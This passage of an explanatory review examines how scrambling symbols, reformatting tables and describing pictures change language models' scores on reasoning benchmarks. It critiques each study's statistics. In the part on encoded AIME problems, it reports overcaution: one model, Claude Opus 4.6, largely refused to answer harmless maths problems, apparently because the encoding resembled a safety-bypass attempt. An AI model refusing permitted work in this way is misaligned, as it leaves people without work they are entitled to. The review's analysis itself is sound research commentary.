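GPT-4's mistakes also looked reasonable. For example, when x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, close to the 39% in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier human data.

The comparison with and without code is flawed because the model had to give only the answer when it worked without code, but could reason at length first when it used code. Some of the gain may come from the reasoning. Counting also explains steps of two letters better than steps of one. To find the letter after v, a solver only has to read the entry after v in the list, which the models could do in Lewis and Mitchell's check.

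Later models have solved such puzzles without code or a familiar alphabet. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, apparently without code.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
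| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% with steps of two. GPT-5.4 scores near 100%, so an ordinary alphabet could add at most 3 points. The effect of scrambling on the other models is unknown because Long and colleagues didn't run the same puzzles in the ordinary alphabet.

Some of the low scores may also reflect strict marking. In one type of puzzle, the solver must repair a sequence with one wrong letter. With steps of two, Qwen3.8 scored 3% on it and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten puzzles of this type, but each of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. The newer models may have given similar answers, which would have been marked wrong because only exact matches to the expected answer counted.

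### Renaming and decoding

Scrambling the alphabet changes the symbols and also adds a step to the puzzle. A model has already learned that m follows l in the ordinary alphabet, but it has to look up what follows l in the scrambled one. Replacing the digits in an ARC grid with punctuation marks doesn't add this step, because the solver can treat ! and ? just as it treated 0 and 1.

Changing a puzzle's symbols is pure *renaming* if the solver can take the same steps in the new symbols without recovering the old ones. The change adds *decoding work* if the solver must first reconstruct the original puzzle. A lower score after pure renaming suggests that the model was relying on familiar symbols. If the score falls after a change that requires decoding, the model may just have failed to decode the puzzle.

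*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to pure renaming. It uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a language the student is unlikely to know, with translations, and asks for new translations. Experts respelled the foreign text in up to six ways per problem by swapping its letters consistently, while keeping any pattern needed to solve the problem. For example, Turkish suffixes change their vowel to match the word, so the experts kept the matching vowels in pairs.

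The best models scored about 59% on the original spellings, and the highest score on the respelled versions was GPT-5's 48%. Knowledge of real languages probably explains much of the drop. When the prompt left out information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, languages that models know well. Khouja and colleagues found a similar drop on five problems that weren't yet public, so models can't simply have memorised the answers.

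Respelling also made the problems harder for people, whose scores fell by 5.7% in a randomised trial with 172 participants and six of the easier problems. Reasoning models lost 5.8% on the same problems, about the same as people. Khouja and colleagues also tested whether odd tokens caused the models' drop, by forcing one model, Aya-23-35B, to read the text letter by letter. That didn't help, but the model scored below 9% in every condition, so the test could hardly have detected an effect.

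*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) mostly adds decoding work. It changes the text of problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, in 14 ways that a program can reverse exactly. Each prompt included an explanation of the change and an instruction to undo it before solving the problem. Some changes were mild, such as writing "3(p)" for p with a note that they mean the same. Others reversed the letters of every word, alternated the letters of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across several rows.

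GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 7% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 41.7%, mainly because it refused to answer. It may have refused because the scrambled text resembled an attempt to bypass its safety rules. The open-weight models lost more, with Qwen3-30B falling by 47% and Nemotron-7B by 55%. Models generally did well on the substitutions closest to renaming, but Qwen3-30B scored zero on the alternated letters and the zigzag.

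Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary text. But a model that can't unscramble a problem never gets to the mathematics, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how well it reasons. Replies were also limited to 32,000 tokens, so any tokens used for decoding were unavailable for the solution. Gemini's score also depended on the direction of the text. It was 98% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. GPT-4 had similar difficulty with upright objects in ARC grids.

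*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions of four types, each with a plain and a disguised version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt includes no worked examples. The family questions have two disguises, and the table uses the harder one.

| Questions | Disguise | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
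| Logic | Statements reworded with negations | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 |
| Family relations | A relation described through a chain of relatives | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 |
| Number series | Numbers replaced by planet names or codes | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 |
| Directions | Added detours that cancel out | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 |

The directions task shows why such drops are hard to interpret. "5 km north and then 3 km east" becomes six movements that end in the same place. The solver has to add up more numbers and so has more chances to make a mistake, which would lower the score even for a model that understood both versions perfectly.

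Replacing the numbers with planet names hides their values, which are part of the puzzle. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, and the names don't show that the series increases in equal steps. A solver who numbers the planets by their order from the Sun gets 2, 4, 5, 6, because the code doesn't follow that order.

Rewording may change the answer to some of the family questions. Borah and colleagues turn "A is the brother of B" into "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". But B's sister-in-law could be the sister of B's spouse, and then her husband isn't B's brother. Two people checked every question and agreed on almost all of them, and students scored up to 99% on both versions, so most readers evidently understood the intended meaning. A model could still lose marks for answering according to the other meaning. GPT-5's average drop of 27% therefore combines the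 effects of extra steps, missing information and possible ambiguity with any effect of unfamiliar wording.

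## Tables as markup, as records and as prose

A digit in an ARC grid stands for the same colour wherever it appears, but the meaning of a number in a table depends on its column. Without the column name, 120 could be a price, a distance or a count of seats. A model reading a table therefore has to match every cell with its column name, and table formats differ a lot in how directly they show that match.

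### One table in five formats

Take a table of three ferries, one of which has no seat count. In Markdown, a light notation for formatting plain text, it looks like this:

```
| Ferry | Built | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1998 | 120 |
| Tern | 2004 | |
| Gull | 2011 | 95 |
```

HTML, the language of web pages, puts a pair of tags around every cell. "tr" marks a row, "th" a column name and "td" an ordinary cell:

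```
<table>
<tr><th>Ferry</th><th>Built</th><th>Seats</th></tr>
<tr><td>Heron</td><td>1998</td><td>120</td></tr>
<tr><td>Tern</td><td>2004</td><td></td></tr>
<tr><td>Gull</td><td>2011</td><td>95</td></tr>
</table>
```

JSON can store each row as a record that repeats the column names:

```
[{"Ferry":"Heron","Built":1998,"Seats":120},
 {"Ferry":"Tern","Built":2004,"Seats":null},
 {"Ferry":"Gull","Built":2011,"Seats":95}]
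```

"Header: value" lines do the same with less punctuation:

```
Ferry: Heron; Built: 1998; Seats: 120
Ferry: Tern; Built: 2004; Seats:
Ferry: Gull; Built: 2011; Seats: 95
```

In prose, the table might become: "The Heron was built in 1998 and has 120 seats. The Tern was built in 2004. The Gull was built in 2011 and has 95 seats."

Markdown and HTML give each column name once, at the top. To interpret 95, a model has to match the third cell in its row to the third name in the header. In the records and the "header: value" lines, the name comes directly before the value. In prose, the name can come before or after the value ("built in 1998", "120 seats") or be left out, as "Ferry" is here.

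Repeating the column names in every record uses more tokens. If a table has R rows and C columns, and a column name takes h tokens on average, the names take C × h tokens in Markdown and HTML, and R × C × h in records. For 50 rows, six columns and two tokens per name, that is 12 tokens against 600. Punctuation also adds length. A row for a fourth ferry, the Skua, built in 2015 with 80 seats, contains ten characters of data but takes 20 characters in Markdown, 35 as a "header: value" line, 40 in JSON, 44 in prose and 46 in HTML.

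Every format except prose keeps the rows in order automatically, though a program may rearrange the columns in JSON because the standard treats the names inside a record as unordered. A prose writer can regroup the facts, for example by listing all the seat counts together, and a reader may then be unable to tell which ferry came after the Tern. Converting the table to prose also loses the empty cell, which every other format shows. The prose doesn't mention the Tern's seats, so a reader can't tell whether the number is missing from the table or the writer forgot it.

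### Adding descriptions to a table

In their symbol-to-language study, Wang, Cheng and colleagues tried describing tables both as "header: value" lines and as model-written prose. The original tables had vertical bars between the cells and gave the column names once. The descriptions were added after the original table, which stayed in the prompt. The study used 500 questions about Wikipedia tables from WikiTableQuestions and 500 statements from TabFact, which a model has to judge true or false. The results table gives the percentage of questions whose answers matched exactly and the percentage of statements judged correctly.

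| Model and prompt | Questions: table alone | With prose | With lines | Statements: table alone | With prose | With lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 79.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 76.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 96.4 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 63.0 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 69.8 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
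| OpenChat, direct | 58.2 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenChat, step by step | 57.0 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 84.6 |

If we treat the scores as independent, GPT-4's gain of 4.4 points from the lines is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. Its gain of 2.2 points from prose is less than one standard error, and its gains on the statements are about 1.5 standard errors.

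But GPT-4 answered the same 500 questions each time, which makes a sharper test possible. A gain of 4.4 points is 22 questions. If the lines fixed b answers and spoiled c, then b − c = 22, and the gain passes the usual 5% test when

(b − c) ÷ √(b + c) > 1.96

which means that b + c must be below 126. So the gain is real unless about a quarter of GPT-4's answers switched between right and wrong. That seems unlikely for a model that got four-fifths of them right both times. The gain from prose is 11 questions, and it would pass only if fewer than 32 answers had switched, which is much less certain.

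The other results point the same way. The lines raised all twelve scores, by 3.3 points on average, and prose raised eleven, with an average gain of 2.3 points. A small real benefit is likely, although these aren't twelve independent tests because the models shared the questions.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to alignment, since the lines put each column name beside its value. But the input also contained the table's contents twice. Appending a second copy of the original table would have shown how much repetition alone helps. The lines may have worked better than the prose because the program that writes them copies every cell, while a model writing prose can leave some out.

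In an earlier study, *Table Meets LLM* (2024), Sui, Zhou and colleagues found that HTML worked better than rows written as text with separators. This doesn't contradict the symbol-to-language result, because they compared formats as alternatives rather than combining them.

### HTML, JSON and Markdown on telecom standards

More recently, *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) compared formats using tables from the technical standards for mobile networks. Many of these tables have merged cells, several levels of headers or footnotes that qualify the values. Experts checked 500 multiple-choice questions about the tables. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for the seven models whose results were reported by format. The last column gives the score for the best combination of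 two or three text formats in one prompt.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (reasoning) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
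| Average tokens per table | 1,224 | 893 | 707 | |

Five of the seven models scored highest with HTML, which Ezzakri and colleagues attribute to its explicit markup of merged cells and headers. But the largest gap between any two formats is 3.4 points, for Gemma, and with 500 questions even that could be due to chance. Averaged over the seven models, HTML leads by about one point but uses 73% more tokens than Markdown, so Markdown is the better choice for someone paying by the token.

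The combinations bear on the symbol-to-language result. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the same table in both JSON and Markdown raised its score by 5.2 points over Markdown alone, and three larger models without special reasoning training gained one to two points from combinations. GPT-4 gained about as much from its appended descriptions, so some of its benefit may have come from seeing the table twice. (Picking the best of several combinations after the fact flatters them slightly.)

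### Why repeated column names might help or hurt

In a Markdown table, a cell in row r comes about r × L tokens after its column name, where L is the number of tokens in a row. This distance grows with each row, and the model has to count separators to find the right name. Records remove both problems by repeating the column name beside each value, but this makes every row C × h tokens longer, where C is the number of columns and h is the average number of tokens each repeated name adds. Values from the same column in adjacent rows are then L + C × h tokens apart instead of L.

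To find how many seats the Gull has, a model needs only one row, and a record keeps the name and value together. To find the ferry with the most seats, it needs the whole column, which records spread out by repeating field names and punctuation. But records also label each value in that column "Seats", so the model can use the label to find the values instead of counting separators. It's unclear from distance alone which effect is larger.

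*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a system that lets a model switch between a table's text and a picture of it while answering a question. An appendix compares JSON records with Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting scientific papers. Using about 200 questions from WikiTableQuestions, the researchers measured the *attention* of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at the point where it produced its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation.

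| Measure | JSON records | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.2% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Attention per table token, relative to the average prompt token | 52% | 36% | 37% |
| Attention per header token, relative to a data token | 1.29 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Spread of attention over the table's contents (lower is more focused) | 4.71 | 5.13 | 5.14 |

Kwok and colleagues conclude that repeating the column names in each row lets the model process the row without going back to a distant header. JSON did better on "who" questions and sums, but worse on "which" questions and questions about order. They attribute the worse results to the extra names and punctuation taking attention away from values in other rows.

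This is weak evidence for the mechanism. JSON beat Markdown by only two questions. The lower figure for header tokens may only reflect dilution, because a name that appears ten times can get less attention per copy but more in total. The result for sums also doesn't fit the mechanism well, because a sum needs values from many rows and JSON did better on sums. JSON seems to hurt models' ability to keep track of order rather than their ability to calculate in general.

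Across all the models and datasets in the study, JSON led Markdown by 1.2 points on tables of up to 263 tokens but trailed it by 1.3 to 4.8 points at all larger sizes. If distance from the header were the main difficulty, JSON should have pulled ahead as tables grew. On WikiTableQuestions alone, it did lead by two points on the largest tables.

The study's standard prompt includes the first 15 rows as JSON, apparently whatever the format under test, which may have blurred these comparisons. The JSON rows could also explain why pictures did so well in this study, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.8% with a picture of the table and at most 72.2% with text. In TeleTables, pictures came with no text version of the table, and they lowered scores from 85.6% to 77.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and from 81.0% to 53.8% for Gemma. A TeleTables picture took 11,607 tokens on average, 16 times as many as Markdown.

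A difference in attention also doesn't necessarily change the score. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traces how models find a cell. The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers strengthen what those cells contribute to the answer. Blocking attention to the table in the first or second quarter of the layers lowered scores by 44 to 65 points.

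HTML spread attention more widely than Markdown in the early layers, perhaps because of its tags, but the model's internal representations of the two formats became more alike in deeper layers. On 2,000 questions, the scores usually differed by about two points or less, which is within the margin of error for most models. So the more focused attention that Kwok and colleagues measured with JSON doesn't show that JSON is a better format.

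### Merged cells and long tables

Many tables in reports have a heading such as "Revenue" that spans two columns, "Q1" and "Q2". Markdown has no notation for a merged cell, so a converter has to repeat the heading or leave a cell blank, and a blank cell can mean either "no value" or "same as the cell beside it". HTML can specify how many columns a cell covers.

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, added a notation for merged cells to Markdown. In their format, also called LTEM, "<<" means a cell continues the one to its left, and "^^" means it continues the one above. They tested it against five existing formats on 4,356 questions about 1,089 artificial tables, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models.

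| Format | Artificial tables: correct | Tokens per artificial table | HiTab: correct | HiTab: numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 | 28.9% | 50.4% |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 215 | 28.1% | 52.0% |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 | 28.5% | 51.5% |
| CSV (values separated by commas) | 80.8% | 149 | 26.6% | 51.5% |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 | 29.2% | 52.7% |

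Merged cells made the tables harder. With Markdown, the models averaged 84.5% on tables with an ordinary header, 78.7% on tables with merged cells and 73.5% on tables that also had several levels of headers. Marking the merged cells, as LTEM does, raised these averages by less than half a point, to 84.7%, 79.1% and 73.7%.

Kim and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of format because they kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer. This probably removed many of the difficult questions where a clear format would help most.

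HiTab, a set of real tables with several levels of headers, has no such filter. On it, HTML led CSV by 2.9 points, and LaTeX rose from last place to second. But HTML's lead shrank to 0.4 points when only the numbers in the answers had to match. The formats seem to have affected how models wrote their answers more than which numbers they found.

Length has a much larger effect than format. In TeleTables, Qwen3 32B answered every question correctly on tables of up to five rows and four columns, but 88% on tables with more than 20 rows or eight columns. In Kwok and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 75–77% on tables of about 300 tokens to 45–47% on the largest ones, which had at least 1,720 tokens. The three text formats were within two points of one another on those largest tables. (The mix of datasets also changes with size, so length doesn't account for the whole fall.)

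Format seems to matter more when the model has to write a table. Kim and colleagues asked three models to rebuild the HiTab tables from verbal descriptions, and measured how closely their output matched a reference table in the same format. On a scale from 0 to 1, HTML scored 0.91, LTEM 0.72 and Markdown 0.55. However, this measure favours HTML because two HTML tables share many tags even if their contents differ.

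### Which questions suit prose

None of these studies both tested prose as the only input and reported scores by type of question. The closest is a controlled study summarised in Megagon Labs' *Representation Matters More Than You Think in LLM Systems*. The researchers merged several columns into passages of text and kept the content the same. Systems that answer questions by running database queries lost 30 to 45 percent of their performance. Language models lost far less, but did worse on long tables and on questions that needed several steps. Hybrid systems, which combine the two approaches, were the most consistent.

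A database query can add up a column called "Seats", but not numbers written in sentences. A language model can read "has 95 seats" about as easily as a table cell. Prose should therefore work well for questions about a single row, such as when the Gull was built, and for questions that depend on understanding a wordy entry. It should work much less well for counting, ranking and adding up, because the values no longer line up in a column and the writer may have left some out or changed their order.

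No markup format is clearly better suited to a particular type of question. In Kim and colleagues' test, the formats other than LaTeX scored 83% to 84% on looking up a value and about 53% on calculating a total or other summary figure. Accuracy depends far more on the type of question than on the format. In TeleTables, Qwen3 32B correctly answered 94.7% of simple lookups, 81.7% of questions that combined many values, and 62.5% of questions with several conditions.

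### Stronger and reasoning-trained models

The gap between formats usually shrinks as models improve, but not always. This table gives that gap in points between the best and worst of JSON, LaTeX and Markdown in Kwok and colleagues' results without their system's planning method. MMQA questions need two or three linked tables, and MMTU questions involve harder tables of the kind professionals use.

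| Model | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA | MMTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 18.2 |

The weakest model has by far the largest gap on MMQA, but on MMTU the strongest model does. GPT-5.4 scored 64.6% on MMTU with Markdown and 46.5% with either JSON or LaTeX, an 18-point difference that is hard to explain by chance. The cause may be how the model used the tools for filtering and sorting the table. It probably isn't trouble reading JSON, since GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, scored 54.5% with JSON. When GPT-5.4 used the planning method, its gap also fell to 5 points and JSON became the best of the three formats.

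A single model can also account for most of an average gap between formats. On Kim and colleagues' artificial tables, five models averaged 3.6 points lower with LaTeX than with LTEM. Qwen3-235B, which scored 15 points lower with LaTeX, accounts for about five-sixths of that gap. The other four models each lost about one point or less. GPT-5 lost 0.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 0.2 could be chance.

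Training for reasoning raises scores much more than a change of format does. Wang, Qin and colleagues tested Table-R1-7B, a model trained on tables with reinforcement learning, and found that step-by-step reasoning raised its score from 69.8% to 82.3% with Markdown and from 70.3% to 81.6% with HTML. In TeleTables, the two reasoning models gained 0.4 and 0.6 points from a combination of formats, compared with 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both scored above 90%, so they had less room to improve, but such models can also do some of the conversion themselves.

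TeleTables includes an example of the kind of mistake that no format can prevent. The task is to pick which of five index numbers stands for a four-layer configuration, and the right answer is 513. Qwen2.5-VL 72B correctly found in the table that four layers correspond to indices 424 to 703, but then wrote that 513 was outside that range and chose 1022. Qwen3 32B found the same range, checked each option against it and answered correctly.

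## Errors and losses in conversion

The prose version of the ferry table contained only true sentences, but it left out an empty cell. Such an omission is one of four ways a conversion can fail.

| Failure | Original | Converted version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | CCCO (propan-1-ol) | "Propionylo" | The model reasons about the wrong molecule |
| Omission | Netherlands: 2 gold, 0 silver, 2 bronze, 4 in total | "a total of 4 medals, including 2 gold and 2 bronze" | The zero is gone |
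| Ambiguity | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | "a block of three 1s in a row of eight, two cells from the left edge" | The words also fit 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Mismatch with the answer key | SWE | Sweden | The scorer rejects a correct answer |

The ambiguous description is invented, and the other examples come from Wang, Cheng and colleagues. In their medal table example, the model's description included Sweden's "0 bronze medals" but omitted the Netherlands' zero silver medals. A reader can still work out the missing zero, but only because the description gives the total (4 − 2 − 2 = 0). The description also omitted the country codes SWE and NED, which a reader can't calculate. A program that converted the table to "header: value" lines kept both the zero and the codes.

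In the last row of the table, the model may have read the table and found the right country. Its answer is marked wrong only because the key contains the abbreviation and the scorer requires an exact match.

### Keeping the original

Keeping the original and appending a description to it limits some of these losses. With the medal table still in the prompt, the model can look up the missing zero, copy "SWE" as its answer, and check an ambiguous phrase against the digits.

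This works only if the model can read the original, which is often what the conversion was meant to help with. A wrong statement is harder to handle, because the prompt then contradicts itself and the answer depends on which version the model follows. In Saadi and Wang's test with wrong drug names, one model usually followed the name. Wang, Cheng and colleagues warn that an invented description can even mislead a model about symbols it would have understood without it.

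### How errors add up

Suppose a model describes each grid of an ARC task separately and gets 95% of the grids right. A task with three demonstration pairs and a test input has seven grids. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven descriptions are right is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

The table shows the same calculation for other tasks and other levels of accuracy.

| Grids described correctly | Two demonstrations (5 grids) | Three demonstrations (7 grids) | Five demonstrations (11 grids) |
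|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 31% |
| 95% | 77% | 70% | 57% |
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

To describe 95% of seven-grid tasks without a mistake, the model would have to get 99.3% of the grids right.

Errors probably cluster, because a model that misdescribes one crowded grid will tend to misdescribe the others in the same task. Clustering leaves more tasks free of errors. If 5% of descriptions are wrong, the share of seven-grid tasks without an error ranges from 65%, when no task has more than one error, to 95%, when every description in an affected task is wrong.

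A task may also remain solvable despite one wrong description. Suppose a solver can find the rule from any two correct pairs out of three. If each description is correct with probability 0.95, a pair is correct with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and at least two pairs are correct with probability 0.97. The test input must also be correct, so about 92% of tasks (0.97 × 0.95) remain solvable. But the solver would have to identify which pair to ignore. A solver that requires the rule to fit every demonstration may reject the right rule because of one false description.

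### What a conversion can't add

A conversion can lose information about the answer, but if it is computed from the input alone, it can't add any. This is the *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. Let X be the original input, Z the converted version and Y the correct answer. The *mutual information* I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Z depends on Y only through X, then

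I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

*Information theory and adaptation* (2010) states the result for both random and fixed transformations, so it also covers a model that words its descriptions differently each time. The two sides of the inequality are equal if the conversion is lossless. Appending the converted version to the original doesn't add information: I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X).

The incomplete description in the opening section, "two black cells, then a block of three blue cells", shows how lost information can limit accuracy. It doesn't give the length of the row. If rows with seven, eight and nine cells are equally common, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of the answer are missing, and even a perfect reasoner could get only a third of these rows right.

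Yet conversions do raise scores. The explanation is that mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could learn, and real models are limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines a quantity I_V(X → Y), the information about Y that a reader can get from X using only a given set of methods, V. Its example is an encrypted message. The encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, but a person can use only the plain text. If t is the decryption program, then

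I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

If a conversion made from the input alone raises a score, the converter did part of the task, the model handles the new form better, or both. The counting program for row puzzles helps mainly by doing part of the task. Spelling out the names of brackets helps mainly by giving the model a form it handles better, and decryption helps in both ways.

Some converters seem to break the rule because they bring in outside knowledge. An emoji's code number says nothing about anger, but the Unicode dictionary turns it into "angry face". The inequality still holds, because the ideal reader is assumed to know the dictionary already. A version for individual strings, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes account of what the converter itself contains. For an input x, an answer y and a conversion program f, it says that

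I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f)

apart from a small constant. Here I measures the information that two strings share, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that does the same job as f. A program that counts cells needs only a few lines, so it can add very little. A language model has billions of parameters, so for model-written descriptions the limit is too loose to rule out much.

None of this applies if the converter has seen the answer. Someone who has solved a puzzle may describe only the objects that matter, which gives away part of the solution. An experimenter who tries several descriptions and keeps the one that scored best is also using the answers.

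### Describing pictures one at a time

In a December 2025 study, Wang, Huang and colleagues sought to find out how many failures on visual puzzles come from misreading the pictures. They had models describe each picture separately, using a prompt that directed them to things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Models then tried to solve the puzzles from the pictures, with or without these descriptions.

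The tests included Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings, works out which concept only the first group shares, and sorts new drawings. In ACRE, the solver sees six demonstrations of whether objects light up a board, then says whether new objects would light it, wouldn't, or can't be judged. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Puzzles | Solver | Pictures alone | With the solver's own descriptions | With GPT-4o's descriptions |
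|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 | |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 | |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 82.5 |

The Mini-ARC percentages match 12 and 30 correct answers out of 149, a difference of about three standard errors. The Bongard-LOGO gain is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors if it rests on 100 tasks, as the round figures suggest. On ACRE, guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time, so if each answer counts separately, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than guessing even with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% that GPT-4o scored from the pictures alone.

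The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. This table combines their two kinds of misreading (of the demonstrations and of the test picture) and their two kinds of reasoning error (in finding the rule and in applying it).

| Puzzles and input | Tasks | Misread | Reasoning error | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
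| Mini-ARC, pictures alone | 50 | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 50 | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures alone | 100 | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 100 | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE, pictures alone | 50 | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 50 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 0 | 9 | 41 |

With pictures alone, misreading accounts for 103 of the 120 failures (86%). Reasoning errors become more common once the model has descriptions. This doesn't mean that descriptions make it reason worse, because only the first mistake in each task is counted. When a description corrects a misreading, any reasoning error that follows is counted instead.

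On the Mini-ARC tasks with no recorded misreading, GPT-4o solved 6 of 11 from pictures alone and 13 of 26 with descriptions. The success rate was about half in both cases, so descriptions helped only by letting GPT-4o read more tasks correctly. This supports the conclusion that misreading was the main obstacle, but it also suggests that GPT-4o would still fail about half of the Mini-ARC tasks even if it read them all correctly. It might fail more, because the tasks it did read correctly were probably the easier ones.

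Errors on single pictures add up across a task. GPT-4o read 22% of the Mini-ARC tasks without a recorded mistake when it had only pictures, and 52% when it had descriptions. If a typical task has seven pictures and errors are independent, it read about 81% of single pictures correctly without descriptions and 91% with them. That moderate improvement on each picture would be enough to more than double the number of tasks it read correctly.

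### Does this separate reading from reasoning?

Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that when the same model writes the descriptions and solves the puzzle, any gain must come from better reading. Isolation keeps the rule out of the descriptions, but the descriptions could still help in ways other than better reading.

Identifying the objects may already be part of finding the rule. In the ARC puzzle that Wang, Huang and colleagues print, the solver has to rotate a 3×3 green object in one corner. The position of a yellow cell in a 2×2 block in the opposite corner gives the angle. A description that lists the green object, the block and the position of its yellow cell already separates the object from the instruction for rotating it, so the solver only has to work out how they are connected. Whether identifying the objects counts as reading or reasoning is partly a matter of definition, since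 Chollet included a sense of objects among the abilities that ARC draws on.

The second stage also kept the original pictures. This protects against omissions, but the experiment therefore never tested whether the descriptions were sufficient by themselves. The model also wrote about every picture before trying to solve anything, and some of the gain might have come from that extra work. A better test for Mini-ARC would use a program to write an exact description of every grid from the underlying data, and compare pictures alone, exact descriptions alone, and both together. The score with exact descriptions alone would show how well the model reasons when it doesn't have to read a picture.

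The ACRE result is less open to these objections. Whichever model wrote the descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 received both the pictures and their descriptions and drew the conclusion itself, yet its score more than doubled when the descriptions came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have chosen more helpful terms, but there is little to describe in an ACRE picture except which objects are present and whether the board is lit. LLaVA-1.5's main problem on ACRE must have been misreading the pictures.

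The findings may not apply to current models, because GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were already old when the study appeared. However, o3, a later model, also read pictures poorly on ConceptARC. The findings also don't show that misreading pictures lowered published ARC scores, because language models normally receive those tasks as rows of digits.

### From prose to formal logic

Some systems convert in the opposite direction, from ordinary language into symbols. A language model translates a problem into formal logic, and a *solver*, a program that follows fixed rules of deduction, works out the answer. The solver makes no reasoning mistakes, but it receives only the formulas, so it can't recover information lost in translation.

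These systems often use *first-order logic*, which has symbols for "for every" (∀), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, give the example "Tom likes every cat that is red", which becomes

∀x ((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x))

or "for every x, if x is a cat and x is red, then Tom likes x". Replacing the arrow with ∧ gives another well-formed formula, but it means that everything in the world is a red cat that Tom likes.

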